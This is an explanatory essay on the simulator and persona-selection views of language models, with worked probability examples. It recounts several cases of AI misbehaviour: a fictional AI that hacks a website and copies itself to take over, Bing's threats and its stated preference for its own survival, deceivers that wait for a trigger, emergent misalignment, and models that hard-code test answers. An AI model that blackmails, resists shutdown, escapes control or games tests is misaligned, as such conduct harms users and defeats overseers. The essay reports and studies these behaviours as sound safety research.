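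Predicting human mistakes also takes skill. An actress who knows you well enough to predict your errors can play you convincingly without being prone to them herself.

Yudkowsky called it "naked mathematical truth" that predicting text is a harder task than being a human. Commenters objected that the comparison depends on how well one has to do each task. Predicting text passably is much easier than predicting it almost perfectly, and being a human has no upper limit either, since smarter people do better at it. Others took Yudkowsky to mean only that the training objective keeps favoring improvement after a model reaches human level, and he confirmed this. This narrower claim is hard to dispute, but it doesn't establish how far any particular model will improve.

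It also doesn't directly refute Cohen and Hutter, because a perfect predictor of human text still writes like a human, even if it needed extra abilities to predict that text. Those abilities become a concern if later training puts them to another use.

### Taking the part of an AI in a story

Gwern Branwen's short story *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022) follows HQU, a system trained by reward on a huge range of tasks, including predicting text. HQU reads an old web page about Clippy, an evil AI that makes paperclips. Its circumstances match Clippy's so well that its predictions improve when it considers that it might be Clippy, and it assigns this possibility a probability of 0.001%.

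HQU then imagines how the story ends, with Clippy seizing the computers and setting its own reward as high as possible. The imagined reward is so large that even a tiny chance of being Clippy outweighs everything else. HQU starts to favor the actions Clippy would take and treats them as further evidence that it is Clippy. The probability it assigns to being Clippy reaches 0.1% and keeps climbing. HQU has live internet access for its training, and it uses this to break into a badly written website and copy itself there. Branwen considers this scenario plausible enough to discuss but not likely.

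Cohen and Hutter consider a version without the reward, in which an imitator comes to believe that its recent actions belong to the origin story of a superintelligence and continues the story. They see no reason for it to believe this when its data comes from humans on Earth, unless the text it is continuing begins such a story. Someone could set this up on purpose, as happened with ChaosGPT, an AI agent instructed to destroy humanity. Even then, they argue, the imitator would write what a human author would write, and no human author knows how to take over the world. If you wrote a story about a superintelligence and your character's actions were carried out on the internet as you typed, the character would fail to take over.

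Leaving out the reward makes a big difference, and some probability theory shows why. Suppose a pure predictor writes a document by repeatedly drawing the next word w from its own predictions. Each word changes the probability that the speaker is Clippy, but the changes cancel out on average:

Σ_w P(w) · P(Clippy | w) = P(Clippy)

A predictor that starts with a 0.001% probability of being Clippy will therefore settle on playing Clippy in at most about one document in 100,000. HQU's probability keeps climbing because reward pushes its actions toward Clippy's, and it then counts those actions as evidence that it is Clippy. In a pure imitator, the risk depends mainly on how the document starts. An opening like that of a thriller about a cornered machine could give Clippy a high probability immediately.

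This makes Cohen and Hutter's exception for stories about AI more important than it sounds, since the emails in the blackmail test could easily pass for the opening of such a story. Their point about human authors limits the damage only to what an author could make work in reality, which rules out a working plan to conquer the world but not an effective blackmail email.

### Models that developers also train by reward

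Cohen and Hutter limit their conclusion to systems that learn only by imitation. They think agents that plan over the long term, including those that learn by reinforcement, pose a far greater risk of extinction, and they want regulators to restrict such agents. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues count all the leading language models of the time as reinforcement learners in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2025). Such models now outperform human experts at some tasks, so they are not limited to the abilities of the people they learned from.

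Most of the replies depend on the system being a pure imitator. The agent that chooses what to attend to was harmless because its training data never showed its choices affecting the outside world. But when developers train a model to use software tools, the data includes the effects of its choices on files and web pages, and its reward depends on those effects. The hidden agent was useless during imitation training because it only approved the simulated human's answers. Tool-use training rewards planning, so it favors keeping an agent that plans, although that agent's goal may be the one the developers intended.

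The reply to Krueger relied on data full of people who don't maximize anything, but a reward for finishing long tasks favors whichever version of the model plans best, even if no human would plan that way. Software now sends the emails that the model writes, so Yudkowsky's simulated reasoner has a way to carry out its plans. A model playing an AI in a story is no longer limited by the author's ability, since it could get its aim from the story and its skill from reinforcement learning. Only the reply to Christiano is unaffected, because reward doesn't make his imaginary universes more plausible. This is all consistent with Cohen and Hutter, who would blame the added danger on the reward.

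The model doesn't leave imitation behind, though. Developers commonly use a penalty to keep it close to the predictor it started from. They look for the behavior π that maximizes

E_π[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here r is the reward, π₀ is the original predictor's behavior, and KL measures how far π has moved from π₀. A larger β keeps the model closer to the predictor. The best solution gives each action a probability proportional to π₀(a) · e^{r(a)/β}.

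The table applies this formula to two actions. The original predictor takes the first action once in a million times, and a flaw in the reward gives that action one point more than the alternatives. The second action is a common human fault that the predictor shows 10% of the time, and the reward gives it one point less than the alternatives.

| β | Rare action that the reward favors | Common fault that the reward punishes |
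|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0003% | 3.9% |
| 0.2 | 0.015% | 0.07% |
| 0.1 | 2.2% | 0.0005% |
| 0.05 | 99.8% | practically zero |

Cohen and colleagues show that this penalty can't reliably control an advanced agent, even if the original predictor learned from someone trustworthy. A predictor that weighs many explanations of its data remains uncertain about what the person would do, so it gives a little probability to things the person would never do. A flawed reward can then multiply that probability enormously, as the bottom row shows. A strong penalty prevents this, but it also preserves more of the faults the predictor learned from people. If the reward is the same for a fault and its alternatives, the formula leaves the fault's probability at 10% for any β.

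## The simulator view of language models

Christiano's copycat and Cohen's household both imitate particular people the developers choose. A language model learns from millions of writers who contradict one another, so it can't behave like all of them at once. On the simulator view, it learns to play any of them, depending on the context. The view treats the network as a predictor with no aims of its own, though the characters it plays may have aims of every kind.

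### The predictor and its characters

The pseudonymous writer janus set out this view in *Simulators*, an essay published in September 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Until then, writers on AI safety had mostly discussed three kinds of AI: agents, which pursue a goal on their own; genies, which carry out an order and wait for the next; and oracles, which answer questions. Scott Alexander's blog post *janus simulators* explains janus's argument that language models like GPT are none of these, though they can imitate all three if the text calls for it.

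janus compares the network to the laws of physics. A student who fails an exam obeys those laws throughout, but nobody concludes that physics doesn't know the material, and the student at the next desk may obey the same laws and pass. Likewise, a single network can write both the detective and the thief in a scene, give them opposite goals, and drop them both when the scene ends. janus calls the network a simulator and the characters simulacra.

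There is good reason to doubt that pretraining gives the network a single goal of predicting text accurately, though such a goal could still arise by accident. As janus argues, a system with this goal would have reasons to write dull text that makes its next prediction easier, and to stop anyone from shutting it down. Pretraining rewards neither behavior, because the network's predictions have no effect on what it must predict next.

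Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe the same idea as role play, but they compare the model to an improviser who hasn't yet settled who the character is, rather than an actor who has studied one part. Their example is the game of twenty questions. A person picks an object at the start and sticks to it, but a chatbot that agrees to think of an object doesn't pick one and just gives answers that fit its earlier ones. If the player gives up, asks for the object, and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits all the answers equally well. A chatbot that can write hidden notes could avoid this by recording an object at the start. Similarly, many characters still fit after a few lines of conversation, and each new line rules some out.

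In February 2023, users reported that Microsoft's Bing chatbot had threatened them with blackmail and declared its love for them. It told one user that it would probably put its own survival first if it had to choose. Shanahan and colleagues attribute such episodes to role play rather than to a hidden self with plans of its own. The training corpus contains many people who say "I" and fear death, and many fictional machines that attack people to survive, so a suitable conversation can lead the model to imitate either. They still consider this behavior dangerous, because a model that is only playing a blackmailer can do real harm if it can send email.

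### How a prompt selects a character

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) tests the idea on an artificial encyclopedia whose authors disagree. A third of the authors believe one set of statements, A, a third believe a different set, B, and a third believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article lists ten statements that its single author believes. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles without author labels.

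The articles the network generated contradicted one another, as the encyclopedia's did, but most were internally consistent, with 31% fitting an A author throughout and 33% fitting a B author. Halfway through an article, a simple readout of the network's internal state identified the type of author with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network in the average state for A articles, it wrote like an A author 89% of the time.

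Write c for the text so far, x for the text that comes next, and s for a possible character. On the simulator view,

P(x | c) = Σ_s P(s | c) · P(x | s, c)

The next text is an average of what all the characters would do, and P(s | c) is the weight of each one. Bayes' rule gives this weight:

P(s | c) ∝ P(s) · P(c | s)

Here P(s) is how common the character is in the corpus, and P(c | s) is how likely a text with that character is to contain the lines in the prompt.

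Suppose a prompt opens like the log of a company's AI system. In texts that open this way, the system turns out to be dutiful 98% of the time and rebellious 2%. Given the chance, a dutiful system threatens an employee in 0.1% of cases and a rebellious one in 60%. The prompt then adds three lines, each more common in texts about rebellious systems than in texts about dutiful ones.

| Line added | How many times as common with a rebel | Weight of the rebel | Chance of a threat |
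|---|---|---|---|
| Opening only | | 2% | 1.3% |
| "The engineers will erase it at midnight." | 8 | 14% | 8.5% |
| "It has read every email in the building." | 5 | 45% | 27% |
| "One of the engineers has a secret." | 4 | 77% | 46% |

None of these lines mentions a threat, and the network's parameters are the same in every row. One more line could undo most of the change. If the next line described the log as part of a routine compliance audit, and such a line were 20 times as common in texts about dutiful systems as in texts about rebellious ones, the rebel's weight would fall back to 14%.

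Prompts also change how real models behave. Andreas discusses results from TruthfulQA, a set of questions whose most common answers online are wrong. With an ordinary prompt, about 38% of a model's answers were truthful. The share rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith, and fell below 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. Neither of these two prompts gave any information about the questions.

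Nardo (2023) points out in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* that praising the assistant in a prompt can also backfire. If a prompt introduces an assistant with an IQ of 9,000, the text is almost certainly fiction, and probably bad fiction, where supposed geniuses make stupid mistakes to move the plot along. Adding that the story is completely true doesn't help, since a novelist could have written that too.

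### Predicting the work of a misaligned AI

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, wanted to use such predictors. For example, a developer could give a model the beginning of an excellent paper on AI safety and have it predict the rest. When they gave GPT-3.5 the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that there was no single solution. It instead wrote an introduction promising a full solution when they labeled the same document a technical report from ARC, a safety research group.

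Hubinger and colleagues treat a language model as a predictor of the whole world that produces its text, including people, machines and websites. A model prompted for a paper better than anything people could write today must therefore account for who wrote it, and the likeliest author may be an advanced AI. The model may also assign some probability to that AI being misaligned. It could then predict the paper a misaligned AI would write, which might look excellent while serving that AI's own ends.

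The mixture formula shows how easily this could happen. Suppose the model starts with a 0.1% probability that a given safety paper has an advanced AI as its author. Such an AI reaches the required quality one time in a hundred, and a human one time in ten million. The weight for an AI author is then 0.001 × 0.01, or 10⁻⁵, and the weight for a human author is about 10⁻⁷, so the model should assign a 99% probability to an AI author. If it also assigns a 50% probability to such an AI being misaligned, about half of the papers it generates will imitate a misaligned AI. For a paper that humans and AIs are equally likely to produce, the probability of an AI author stays at 0.1%.

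A language model can simulate a misaligned AI even if its training corpus contains no text written by one, because it can extrapolate from what people have written about such systems. A model of ordinary ability couldn't write what a superintelligence would write, but Hubinger and colleagues still wouldn't trust it if it were simulating a malicious superintelligence, just as they wouldn't trust a person doing their best to act like one.

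They also consider it highly unsafe to have a powerful predictor continue the lines of a speaker labeled as an AI, which is a common way to build a chatbot. They would rather have the model predict humans doing difficult work in a world without advanced AI. A prompt can't guarantee this, because it is only one more observation for the model to explain, and somebody could have faked it. They suggest a partial remedy, which is to train on text labeled with its true date and web address so that users can specify both directly.

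In 2023 the danger seemed fairly remote, because models rarely predicted the future. GPT-3.5 used "today" to mean the present even when the instructions set the text in a later year. An earlier version often classified newspaper articles dated after 2022 as inauthentic, but it was inconsistent and might reject an article dated 2050 while accepting the same article dated 2100. Hubinger and colleagues guessed that models mostly simulate a different version of the present. That tendency offers less protection as AI systems write more of the web, because a model that simulates only the present will still simulate AI authors.

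### The Waluigi effect

Luigi is a Nintendo character, and Waluigi is his wicked counterpart. Nardo uses their names for the claim that training a model to have a good property makes the opposite property easier to bring out. One reason is that rules tend to appear near violations. For example, a forum that bans a topic has probably had trouble with it. Another is that a detailed description of a character comes close to describing the character's opposite, since each trait only has to be reversed. Stories also often pair opposite characters, like the dog-loving couple and Cruella de Vil in *101 Dalmatians*.

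Nardo also conjectured that long conversations will tend to end with the model simulating the deceiver. The argument is that a deceiver can act like a good character for a while, so a polite reply is consistent with both. An openly hostile reply rules out the good character, who would never act that way. Nardo pointed to Bing, which turned hostile in many published conversations and never seemed to turn friendly again.

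A small calculation tests this. Suppose the deceiver starts with a weight of 10% and misbehaves in 5% of replies, while the good character never misbehaves. After n good replies in a row, the deceiver's weight is

P(deceiver | n good replies) = 0.1 × 0.95ⁿ / (0.1 × 0.95ⁿ + 0.9)

| Number of replies | Deceiver's weight if all were good | Chance of at least one bad reply by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0% |
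| 10 | 6.2% | 4.0% |
| 50 | 0.8% | 9.2% |
| 100 | 0.07% | 9.9% |

Each polite reply is slight evidence against the deceiver, so a conversation that has gone well keeps getting safer. The total chance of a bad turn never exceeds the deceiver's initial 10% probability. Nardo's premise is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. Commenters raised similar objections, and Nardo replied that they might be right about the math.

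Even if the good character misbehaves once in 10,000 replies, a bad reply is still much stronger evidence than a good one. A single bad reply raises the deceiver's weight from 10% to 98%, and it takes about 120 good replies in a row to bring it back to 10%.

Some commenters defended part of the conjecture by noting that real models have limited context windows. If the window holds only the last ten replies, the deceiver's weight can't fall below 6.2%, and each further reply has about a 0.3% chance of going wrong. Over 1,000 replies, the chance that at least one goes wrong is about 96%. An exposed deceiver who stays hostile will also soon fill the window with hostile replies, so the model won't recover. With a window of 100 replies, the chance over the same 1,000 replies falls to about 13%, so the problem shrinks as context windows grow.

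A deceiver who waits for a particular phrase before misbehaving is harder to rule out. Nardo suggested in the comments that training had already removed the characters who slip at random and left the ones who wait. Until the phrase comes up, such a character acts exactly like a good one, so good behavior is no evidence against it, and its weight stays at 10% however long the conversation lasts.

The claim that training for a good property strengthens its opposite has less support. *thoughts on the waluigi effect*, a reply to the post, argues that this won't happen with a simple property if both it and its opposite are already in the corpus. The mixture formula also suggests this, because good examples reduce the weight of any character who would have acted differently. The switch from a good character to a bad one, supposedly permanent, also sometimes reverses. One commenter tricked ChatGPT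 into a harmful reply and found that it returned to normal on further requests, and another noted that fiction has plenty of good people who pretend to be bad.

### The underspecified assistant

A prompt can only select from characters the model can play, and until recently the pretraining corpus had very little about real AI assistants. Shanahan and colleagues describe how developers could still make a chatbot from a base model. They began the conversation with a short script, which contained a brief description of the assistant and some sample dialogue, and the model continued the script.

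The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2025) argues in *the void* that the assistant character was highly underspecified at first. According to one reader's summary, models filled it in partly from whatever people say about language models.

This could matter because, under the mixture formula, a short description fits many characters, and the weight each one gets depends on the corpus. A polite and knowledgeable AI might or might not fear being shut down, resent its instructions, or act differently when nobody is watching. If the script doesn't specify these traits, the model has to infer them from the corpus, which includes a lot of science fiction and speculation about whether future AI will have them. A script about a polite and knowledgeable doctor would leave just as much unspecified, but the model could draw on the corpus's many descriptions of real doctors.

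A commenter on Nardo's post had noticed the same gap in 2023, writing that GPT's training data included few conversations with helpful AI assistants, so GPT had to make up what such an assistant would be like. The commenter proposed training on text in which the assistant stays helpful and corrects its small lapses, and was annoyed that Bing's outbursts were now on the web for later models to learn from.

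One reader of nostalgebraist's essay compared language models with people, who also take on roles from the stories around them. People have their own needs, which lead them to keep some roles and reject others. The reader thought a language model would try to overcome its prejudices only if its training data contained stories of people who tried to overcome theirs.

Evan Hubinger agreed with nearly all of the essay, but he disagreed that talking about possible future alignment problems substantially affects models. This disagreement is mostly about how much such talk matters compared with everything else that shapes the assistant, which researchers can investigate by changing what the training text says about AI.

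### Objections to the view as an account of base models

The mixture formula is true of any predictor, so it is less informative than it looks. One could treat every possible document as a separate "character" who writes only that document, and the sum would still equal the predictor's output. Nardo acknowledged in the comments that the same model can be divided into characters in many different ways. The simulator view therefore needs evidence that models represent something like characters internally and use them when they write.

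There is some evidence that language models represent an author's state of mind. Besides the encyclopedia network, Andreas cites a network that researchers trained on 82 million Amazon product reviews without the star ratings. A single unit in it tracked whether the reviewer liked the product, and the researchers could make the network write praise or complaints by setting that unit's value. But liking a product is much simpler than having plans and loyalties, and Andreas describes the evidence as covering only "narrow slices" of what an author believes and wants.

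Models also write things that no coherent character would. Andreas quotes a sample in which the narrator never ate grilled cheese before their mother died, but also says their mother always made it for them as a child. Andreas attributes such errors to the model failing to infer the author's state of mind or failing to use it. That is reasonable, but if every lapse counts as a poor simulation, it is hard to say what behavior would refute the simulator view.

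Another objection is that characters are the wrong unit of analysis. Hubinger and colleagues think it implausible that a capable model simulates just one person at a time, because what people write depends on their surroundings. Some text, such as an automatic timestamp, has no character behind it. In fiction, the author's intentions matter as well as the character's. A rebellious machine in a novel may fail because the plot requires it, so even if we know that a model is playing a rebel, we can't infer how competent the rebellion will be.

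The network also might not be a simulator. Hubinger and colleagues list several alternatives, including a loose collection of rules of thumb, an agent that tries to minimize its own prediction error, and a deceptive agent that seeks power. Any of these might predict the training text well, so developers can't tell from good predictions alone which one they have built. Hubinger and colleagues think pretraining is relatively unlikely to produce a deceptive agent, partly because prediction is such a simple objective. Researchers who expect the network to have goals of its own mostly expect them to come from later training.

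Shanahan and colleagues confine their account to base models and think the distinction between simulator and character might start to break down after reinforcement learning. They cite experiments in which some reinforcement learning made chatbots more likely to express a desire for self-preservation, though the researchers would still describe this as role play. Midtraining on instructions further complicates the account, because it may give the assistant far more weight than the other characters before post-training begins.

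## The view that post-training selects a learned character

The simulator view explains how a prompt can bring out one character while the network stays the same. Post-training does change the network. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model*, a post on Anthropic's alignment blog, that post-training mainly changes which character the network plays. They don't claim the idea is original, and they credit janus, Andreas, nostalgebraist and others. They wanted to name the idea, state it carefully and collect the evidence.

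### What the view claims

According to Marks and colleagues, a pretrained network already represents many possible characters for the Assistant, including helpful, rude and manipulative ones. Post-training on an input and a reply raises the weight of the characters who would have replied that way and lowers the weight of the others. The result is still a distribution over characters, so the prompt and chance still affect which version of the Assistant appears. The Assistant's traits largely determine how the finished product behaves.

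Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short summary of the post, adds that these changes happen roughly within the space of existing characters. Post-training makes the Assistant more knowledgeable and helpful, but it remains a human-like character that the network acts out. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophy paper, describes the Assistant as a privileged persona because training shifts weight toward it without removing the others.

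Under this view, post-training can still teach new skills. No character in the pretraining corpus knew the format Claude uses to call software tools, so the network has to learn that the Assistant knows it. The Assistant can also differ between conversations, and the network can stop simulating the Assistant entirely. For example, when users ask some assistants to repeat a word many times, the output eventually turns into something like raw pretraining text.

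Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant character accounts for all of a model's behavior or the network could also acquire its own goals. *Are we aligning the model or just its mask* applies the view to three common alignment techniques and concludes that the effect of each depends partly on the answer to this question.

On this view, developers should ask what sort of person would give a reply, as well as whether the reply is acceptable. A company that wants its assistant to keep its instructions secret, for example, could train it to say either that it has no instructions or that it can't share them. Both replies keep the secret, but the first is a lie, so Marks and colleagues predict that training on it would make the Assistant more willing to lie in general.

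### Training examples as evidence

The best-known evidence for the view is emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code, and the model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. Marks and colleagues explain this by arguing that a malicious character is likely to slip security holes into code that somebody else requested, so training on such code selects for that character.

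Suppose the network considers three characters for the Assistant. Write P(s) for the weight of character s before training, x for the request and y for the reply. The new weight is

P(s | x, y) ∝ P(s) · P(y | x, s)

This is the same rule that gave the weights for prompts, with a training example in place of a line of text. The table applies the rule to one piece of insecure code, first when the user didn't ask for the flaw and then when the user did.

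| Character | Weight before | Chance of writing it unasked | Weight after | Chance of writing it on request | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 90% | 1% | 17% | 90% | 90% |
| Malicious | 5% | 60% | 56% | 95% | 5.3% |
| Sarcastic | 5% | 30% | 28% | 85% | 4.7% |

When nobody asked for the flaw, the three characters contribute 0.009, 0.030 and 0.015 to the probability of the reply, for a total of 0.054. The malicious character contributes 0.030, or 56% of the total, so a single example makes it the most likely character. Its malice then also affects answers that have nothing to do with code.

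The rule predicts the direction of the change better than its size, which it overstates if taken literally. A second example would raise the malicious character to 80% and cut the helpful one to 0.4%, and thousands of examples would leave almost no trace of the helpful one. But in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), a model trained on bad medical advice had a broad misalignment rate of only about 21%. Marks and colleagues themselves think it somewhat too strong to treat fine-tuning as nothing more than new evidence for a predictor.

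A commenter on the post objected that the view could have explained the opposite result equally well. Most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious, so a model that stayed harmless after this training would also have seemed to confirm the view. One of the authors replied that the training examples don't look like ordinary carelessness. The assistant fills in a few missing lines, and those lines always contain a vulnerability. In about a sixth of the examples, it gives everyone full access to a file for no apparent reason.

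The author also pointed out that malice only has to become more likely than it was. Suppose the example also includes a careless programmer, with a weight of 10% taken from the helpful character and the same 60% chance of writing insecure code as the malicious one. After one example of insecure code, the careless programmer is the most likely character, at 53%, but the malicious character has still risen from 5% to 27%.

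The commenter found another result harder to reinterpret. A model trained to use outdated names for birds began to answer other questions as though it were the 19th century, giving the number of US states as 38. Even so, the commenter wanted surprising predictions made in advance, which would be more convincing than explanations of known results.

### Asking for the bad behavior

The last two columns of the table show why a request matters so much. A helpful programmer will also write insecure code if a user asks for it, perhaps to teach a class, so complying is little evidence of malice. Anthropic compares this to the difference between a child learning to bully and learning to play a bully in a school play.

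In October 2025, two teams turned this into a training method called inoculation prompting. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained models on Python solutions that cheated by hard-coding the answer to a visible test. Each training prompt included a request for code that would pass that test and fail on other inputs. When the researchers then removed the request, these models cheated less and solved more problems than models trained on the same solutions without the request. The method also reduced flattery and insults in models trained on examples of them.

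Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, placed a single sentence, "You are a malicious, evil assistant," before the training examples. This greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets, and the models still learned the narrow behavior in each. For the insecure code, the researchers also tried a prompt worded almost the same as one that worked, but without mentioning the flaw. It had no protective effect, so the method depends on the prompt's content.

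Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt makes the bad replies less surprising, so training changes the model as a whole less. This explanation fits the persona selection model, but some details don't fit either one well. Wichers and colleagues found that one base model never cheated on request before training, yet including the same requests during training still protected it. The requests can't have made cheating much less surprising to that model, at least at the start.

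One of Tan's datasets also contained nothing harmful, only strange tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, yet training on it caused emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues think the model perceived ill intent in these answers. An internet troll might well give such answers, but this result would have been hard to predict from the persona selection model.

The method is also sensitive to wording. In a test on flattery, telling the model to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct worked far better than telling it to "respond" as if it was.

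A more serious problem is that the bad behavior can come back. Tan and colleagues found that the prompt "You write insecure code" could still bring out broad misalignment in an inoculated model. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that similar prompts, harmless ones and even ones with the opposite meaning can do the same. According to *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), the prompts that restore most of the behavior are those that put the network in a state close to the one the inoculation prompt produced.

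Inoculation therefore seems to confine the malicious character to certain contexts instead of keeping it out of the model. The persona selection model is consistent with this because it describes the trained Assistant as a distribution that still depends on the prompt. But a developer who tests an inoculated model only with ordinary prompts could easily miss that character.

### Villains and jokers inside the network

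As a model reads text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can look for directions in these numbers that correspond to concepts. They can then test whether a direction affects the output by adding or subtracting it while the model writes, which is called steering.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used this approach on GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They trained a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into separate features, on some of the model's pretraining text and obtained 2.1 million features. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car repair, which made it broadly misaligned, and looked for the features whose activity had risen most. They steered the model with 1,000 of these features and kept the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment.

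The strongest feature was most active on quotes from morally dubious characters and on prompts meant to get around a model's safety training by giving it a role to play. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it suppressed the misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. Several of the other nine features responded to sarcasm, so the malicious and sarcastic characters in the table both correspond to features in a real network.

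The kind of bad advice also mattered. Some of it was cartoonishly wrong, such as telling people never to see a doctor, and some was subtly wrong. Models trained on the cartoonish advice gave more absurd answers, and a feature for sarcasm in fiction was more active in them. The persona selection model would predict this, because a joker is much more likely to give absurd advice than subtly wrong advice.

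Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers. The reward was only a number, so it gave the model no malicious character to copy, but the model still became broadly misaligned. In its written reasoning, it sometimes adopted a "bad boy" persona or mentioned "AntiGPT". The reward explains why the model gave wrong answers, but the persona most likely came from earlier training text. A faulty reward and an inherited disposition can therefore both contribute to the same misconduct.

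About 120 examples of secure code were enough to bring a misaligned GPT-4o back to nearly normal. Such a quick reversal is easier to explain if the training that made the model misaligned had given more weight to an existing character than if it had built a new one. The reversal may be incomplete, though. *Conditional misalignment* found that both inoculation and later training on harmless data can leave misalignment that certain prompts bring out.

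Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes a simpler way to find such directions. Researchers prompt a model to answer in an evil way and in a harmless way, then take the difference between the two sets of activations. They found vectors for evil, flattery and a tendency to make things up in two small open models. The evil vector became active before an evil answer began, so researchers could use it to predict such an answer. Training on wrong answers to math problems made the models more evil as well as less accurate.

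Adding the evil vector during this kind of training kept the models from becoming more evil, with little loss of ability. Anthropic compares the method to a vaccine. The explanation resembles the one for inoculation prompting, in that the model doesn't need to change its own character to fit the data if the researchers add the vector themselves.

Later work supports these results but also shows their limits. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* found similar features in four open models, and steering with a single feature raised misalignment to as much as 62%. Fine-tuning on bad data also weakened features connected with being an assistant. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, removing the persona direction from the medical model cut its misalignment rate from about 21% to about 10%, while removing a random direction made almost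 no difference. Something other than the persona direction must account for the remaining half.

### The Assistant before post-training

If post-training selects an existing character, the base model should contain signs of that character. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for them. They had three open models play 275 roles, including editor, jester and ghost, and answer 240 questions in each. They averaged the activations for each role and worked out the main ways the averages differed.

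In all three models, the main difference between roles ran from bards, ghosts and hermits at one end to reviewers, analysts and consultants at the other. The ordinary Assistant was almost at the consultants' end. Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant Axis as the direction from the average role to the ordinary Assistant.

They tested base models for this structure in two ways. When they fed answers from Google's post-trained Gemma 2 into its base version, the main differences between roles were almost identical in the two models. This shows that the base model can tell the roles apart, but it was only reading text the post-trained model had written.

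The other test is more informative because the base models wrote the text themselves. Lu and colleagues steered the base versions of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 toward the Assistant and had them continue sentences such as "My job is to". With steering, the speakers in the continuations were more often therapists or consultants, less often had a religious purpose, and more often described themselves with words like "friendly" and "kind". Lu and colleagues conclude that the Assistant mainly inherits from helpful human characters and acquires its association with AI later.

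This is fairly reassuring because it means the characters in the corpus most similar to the Assistant are professionals rather than machines like HAL 9000. But the sentences didn't identify the speaker as an AI, so the test doesn't show what the base models would predict about one. The base models' pretraining or midtraining data may also have included chatbot conversations.

Other studies compare training stages directly. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that persona vectors form early in pretraining, and that vectors taken from base models still steer the fully post-trained versions. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that a simple readout detects emotion equally well in base and post-trained models, and presents this as direct support for the persona selection model. This support is rather weak, because any good predictor of human text needs to recognize emotion.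 Both studies show that post-training reuses representations the network already has, but they don't establish where the Assistant's aims come from.

Lu and colleagues also found that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to the Assistant. In simulated conversations, the models stayed close to the Assistant when the topic was code or writing, but moved away when users described emotional troubles or pressed the models on whether they were self-aware. How close a model was to the Assistant depended mostly on the user's latest message, which is some evidence against Nardo's idea that a model switches permanently to a bad character.

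Lu and colleagues gave models a role, asked an unrelated question and then made a harmful request. Models that had moved further from the Assistant complied more often, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. Moving away isn't harmful in itself, though, and the particular role also mattered. Models playing angels and demons were about equally far from the Assistant, but those playing demons gave more harmful answers. Keeping the models' activations within the Assistant's normal range cut harmful answers to role-play prompts by nearly 60% without making the models less capable.

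### Describing a character instead of demonstrating it

Most training examples show the Assistant doing something. Under the persona selection model, a plain statement about the Assistant should also count as evidence. Marks and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which researchers trained models on descriptions of an invented chatbot, Pangolin, that always answers in German.

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, invented seven such chatbots, each with its own task. They fine-tuned the base version of GPT-3 on descriptions of the chatbots, with no examples of the tasks. At test time, the prompt gave a chatbot's name and a question in English, and the model had to perform that chatbot's task based on the descriptions from fine-tuning.

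When the training data repeated a single description of each chatbot 300 times, the model behaved as described in at most 6% of cases, compared with 2% before training. The researchers didn't consider this a real improvement. Accuracy rose to 17% when the data instead contained 300 different paraphrases, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin". Even small models learned to recite the descriptions, but larger models were better at acting on them.

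An accuracy of 17% is modest, and summaries that mention only the German replies make the result sound more impressive. Still, it shows that a description can produce behavior that was never demonstrated. It also suggests that one widely copied sentence about AI may have less effect than the same claim worded independently many times, as claims about AI usually are on the web.

Another of their experiments combined descriptions with reinforcement learning. A small model had to write film reviews as Pangolin. It earned up to 1 point for a positive tone and 10 points for writing in German, which the prompt never mentioned. Without training on descriptions of Pangolin using German, the model never found the bonus, and its reward leveled off at 0.94. A model trained on those descriptions wrote in German 88% of the time after 500 training steps, and its reward reached 9.16.

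Here, a few sentences of text determined which behavior the model tried, and so what the reward could strengthen. After this training, the model also tended to write in German when the prompt named other chatbots, so the habit had spread beyond the character it began with. Something similar could happen if text about AI led a model to try a harmful action that its training then rewarded.

Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned models on small artificial datasets, so their results don't show how strongly descriptions of AI in a full pretraining corpus affect the Assistant. Experiments that change the pretraining text test this more directly.

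### Mistakes, missing features and rival explanations

Marks and colleagues discuss several kinds of behavior that no human character would show. Models that are good at advanced mathematics have claimed that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. When a user asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, the model concluded in its reasoning that it does, began its answer by saying that it doesn't, and then corrected itself.

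Proponents of the persona selection model attribute such lapses to the network's failed attempts to play the Assistant. Similarly, a novelist who wrongly believes that water boils at 50°C might have a scientist say so, and the scientist is still a character. They would count the line as evidence against their view only if the novelist wrote it for some other purpose, such as sending a coded message to readers. As with the simulator view, this defense makes the persona selection model harder to refute.

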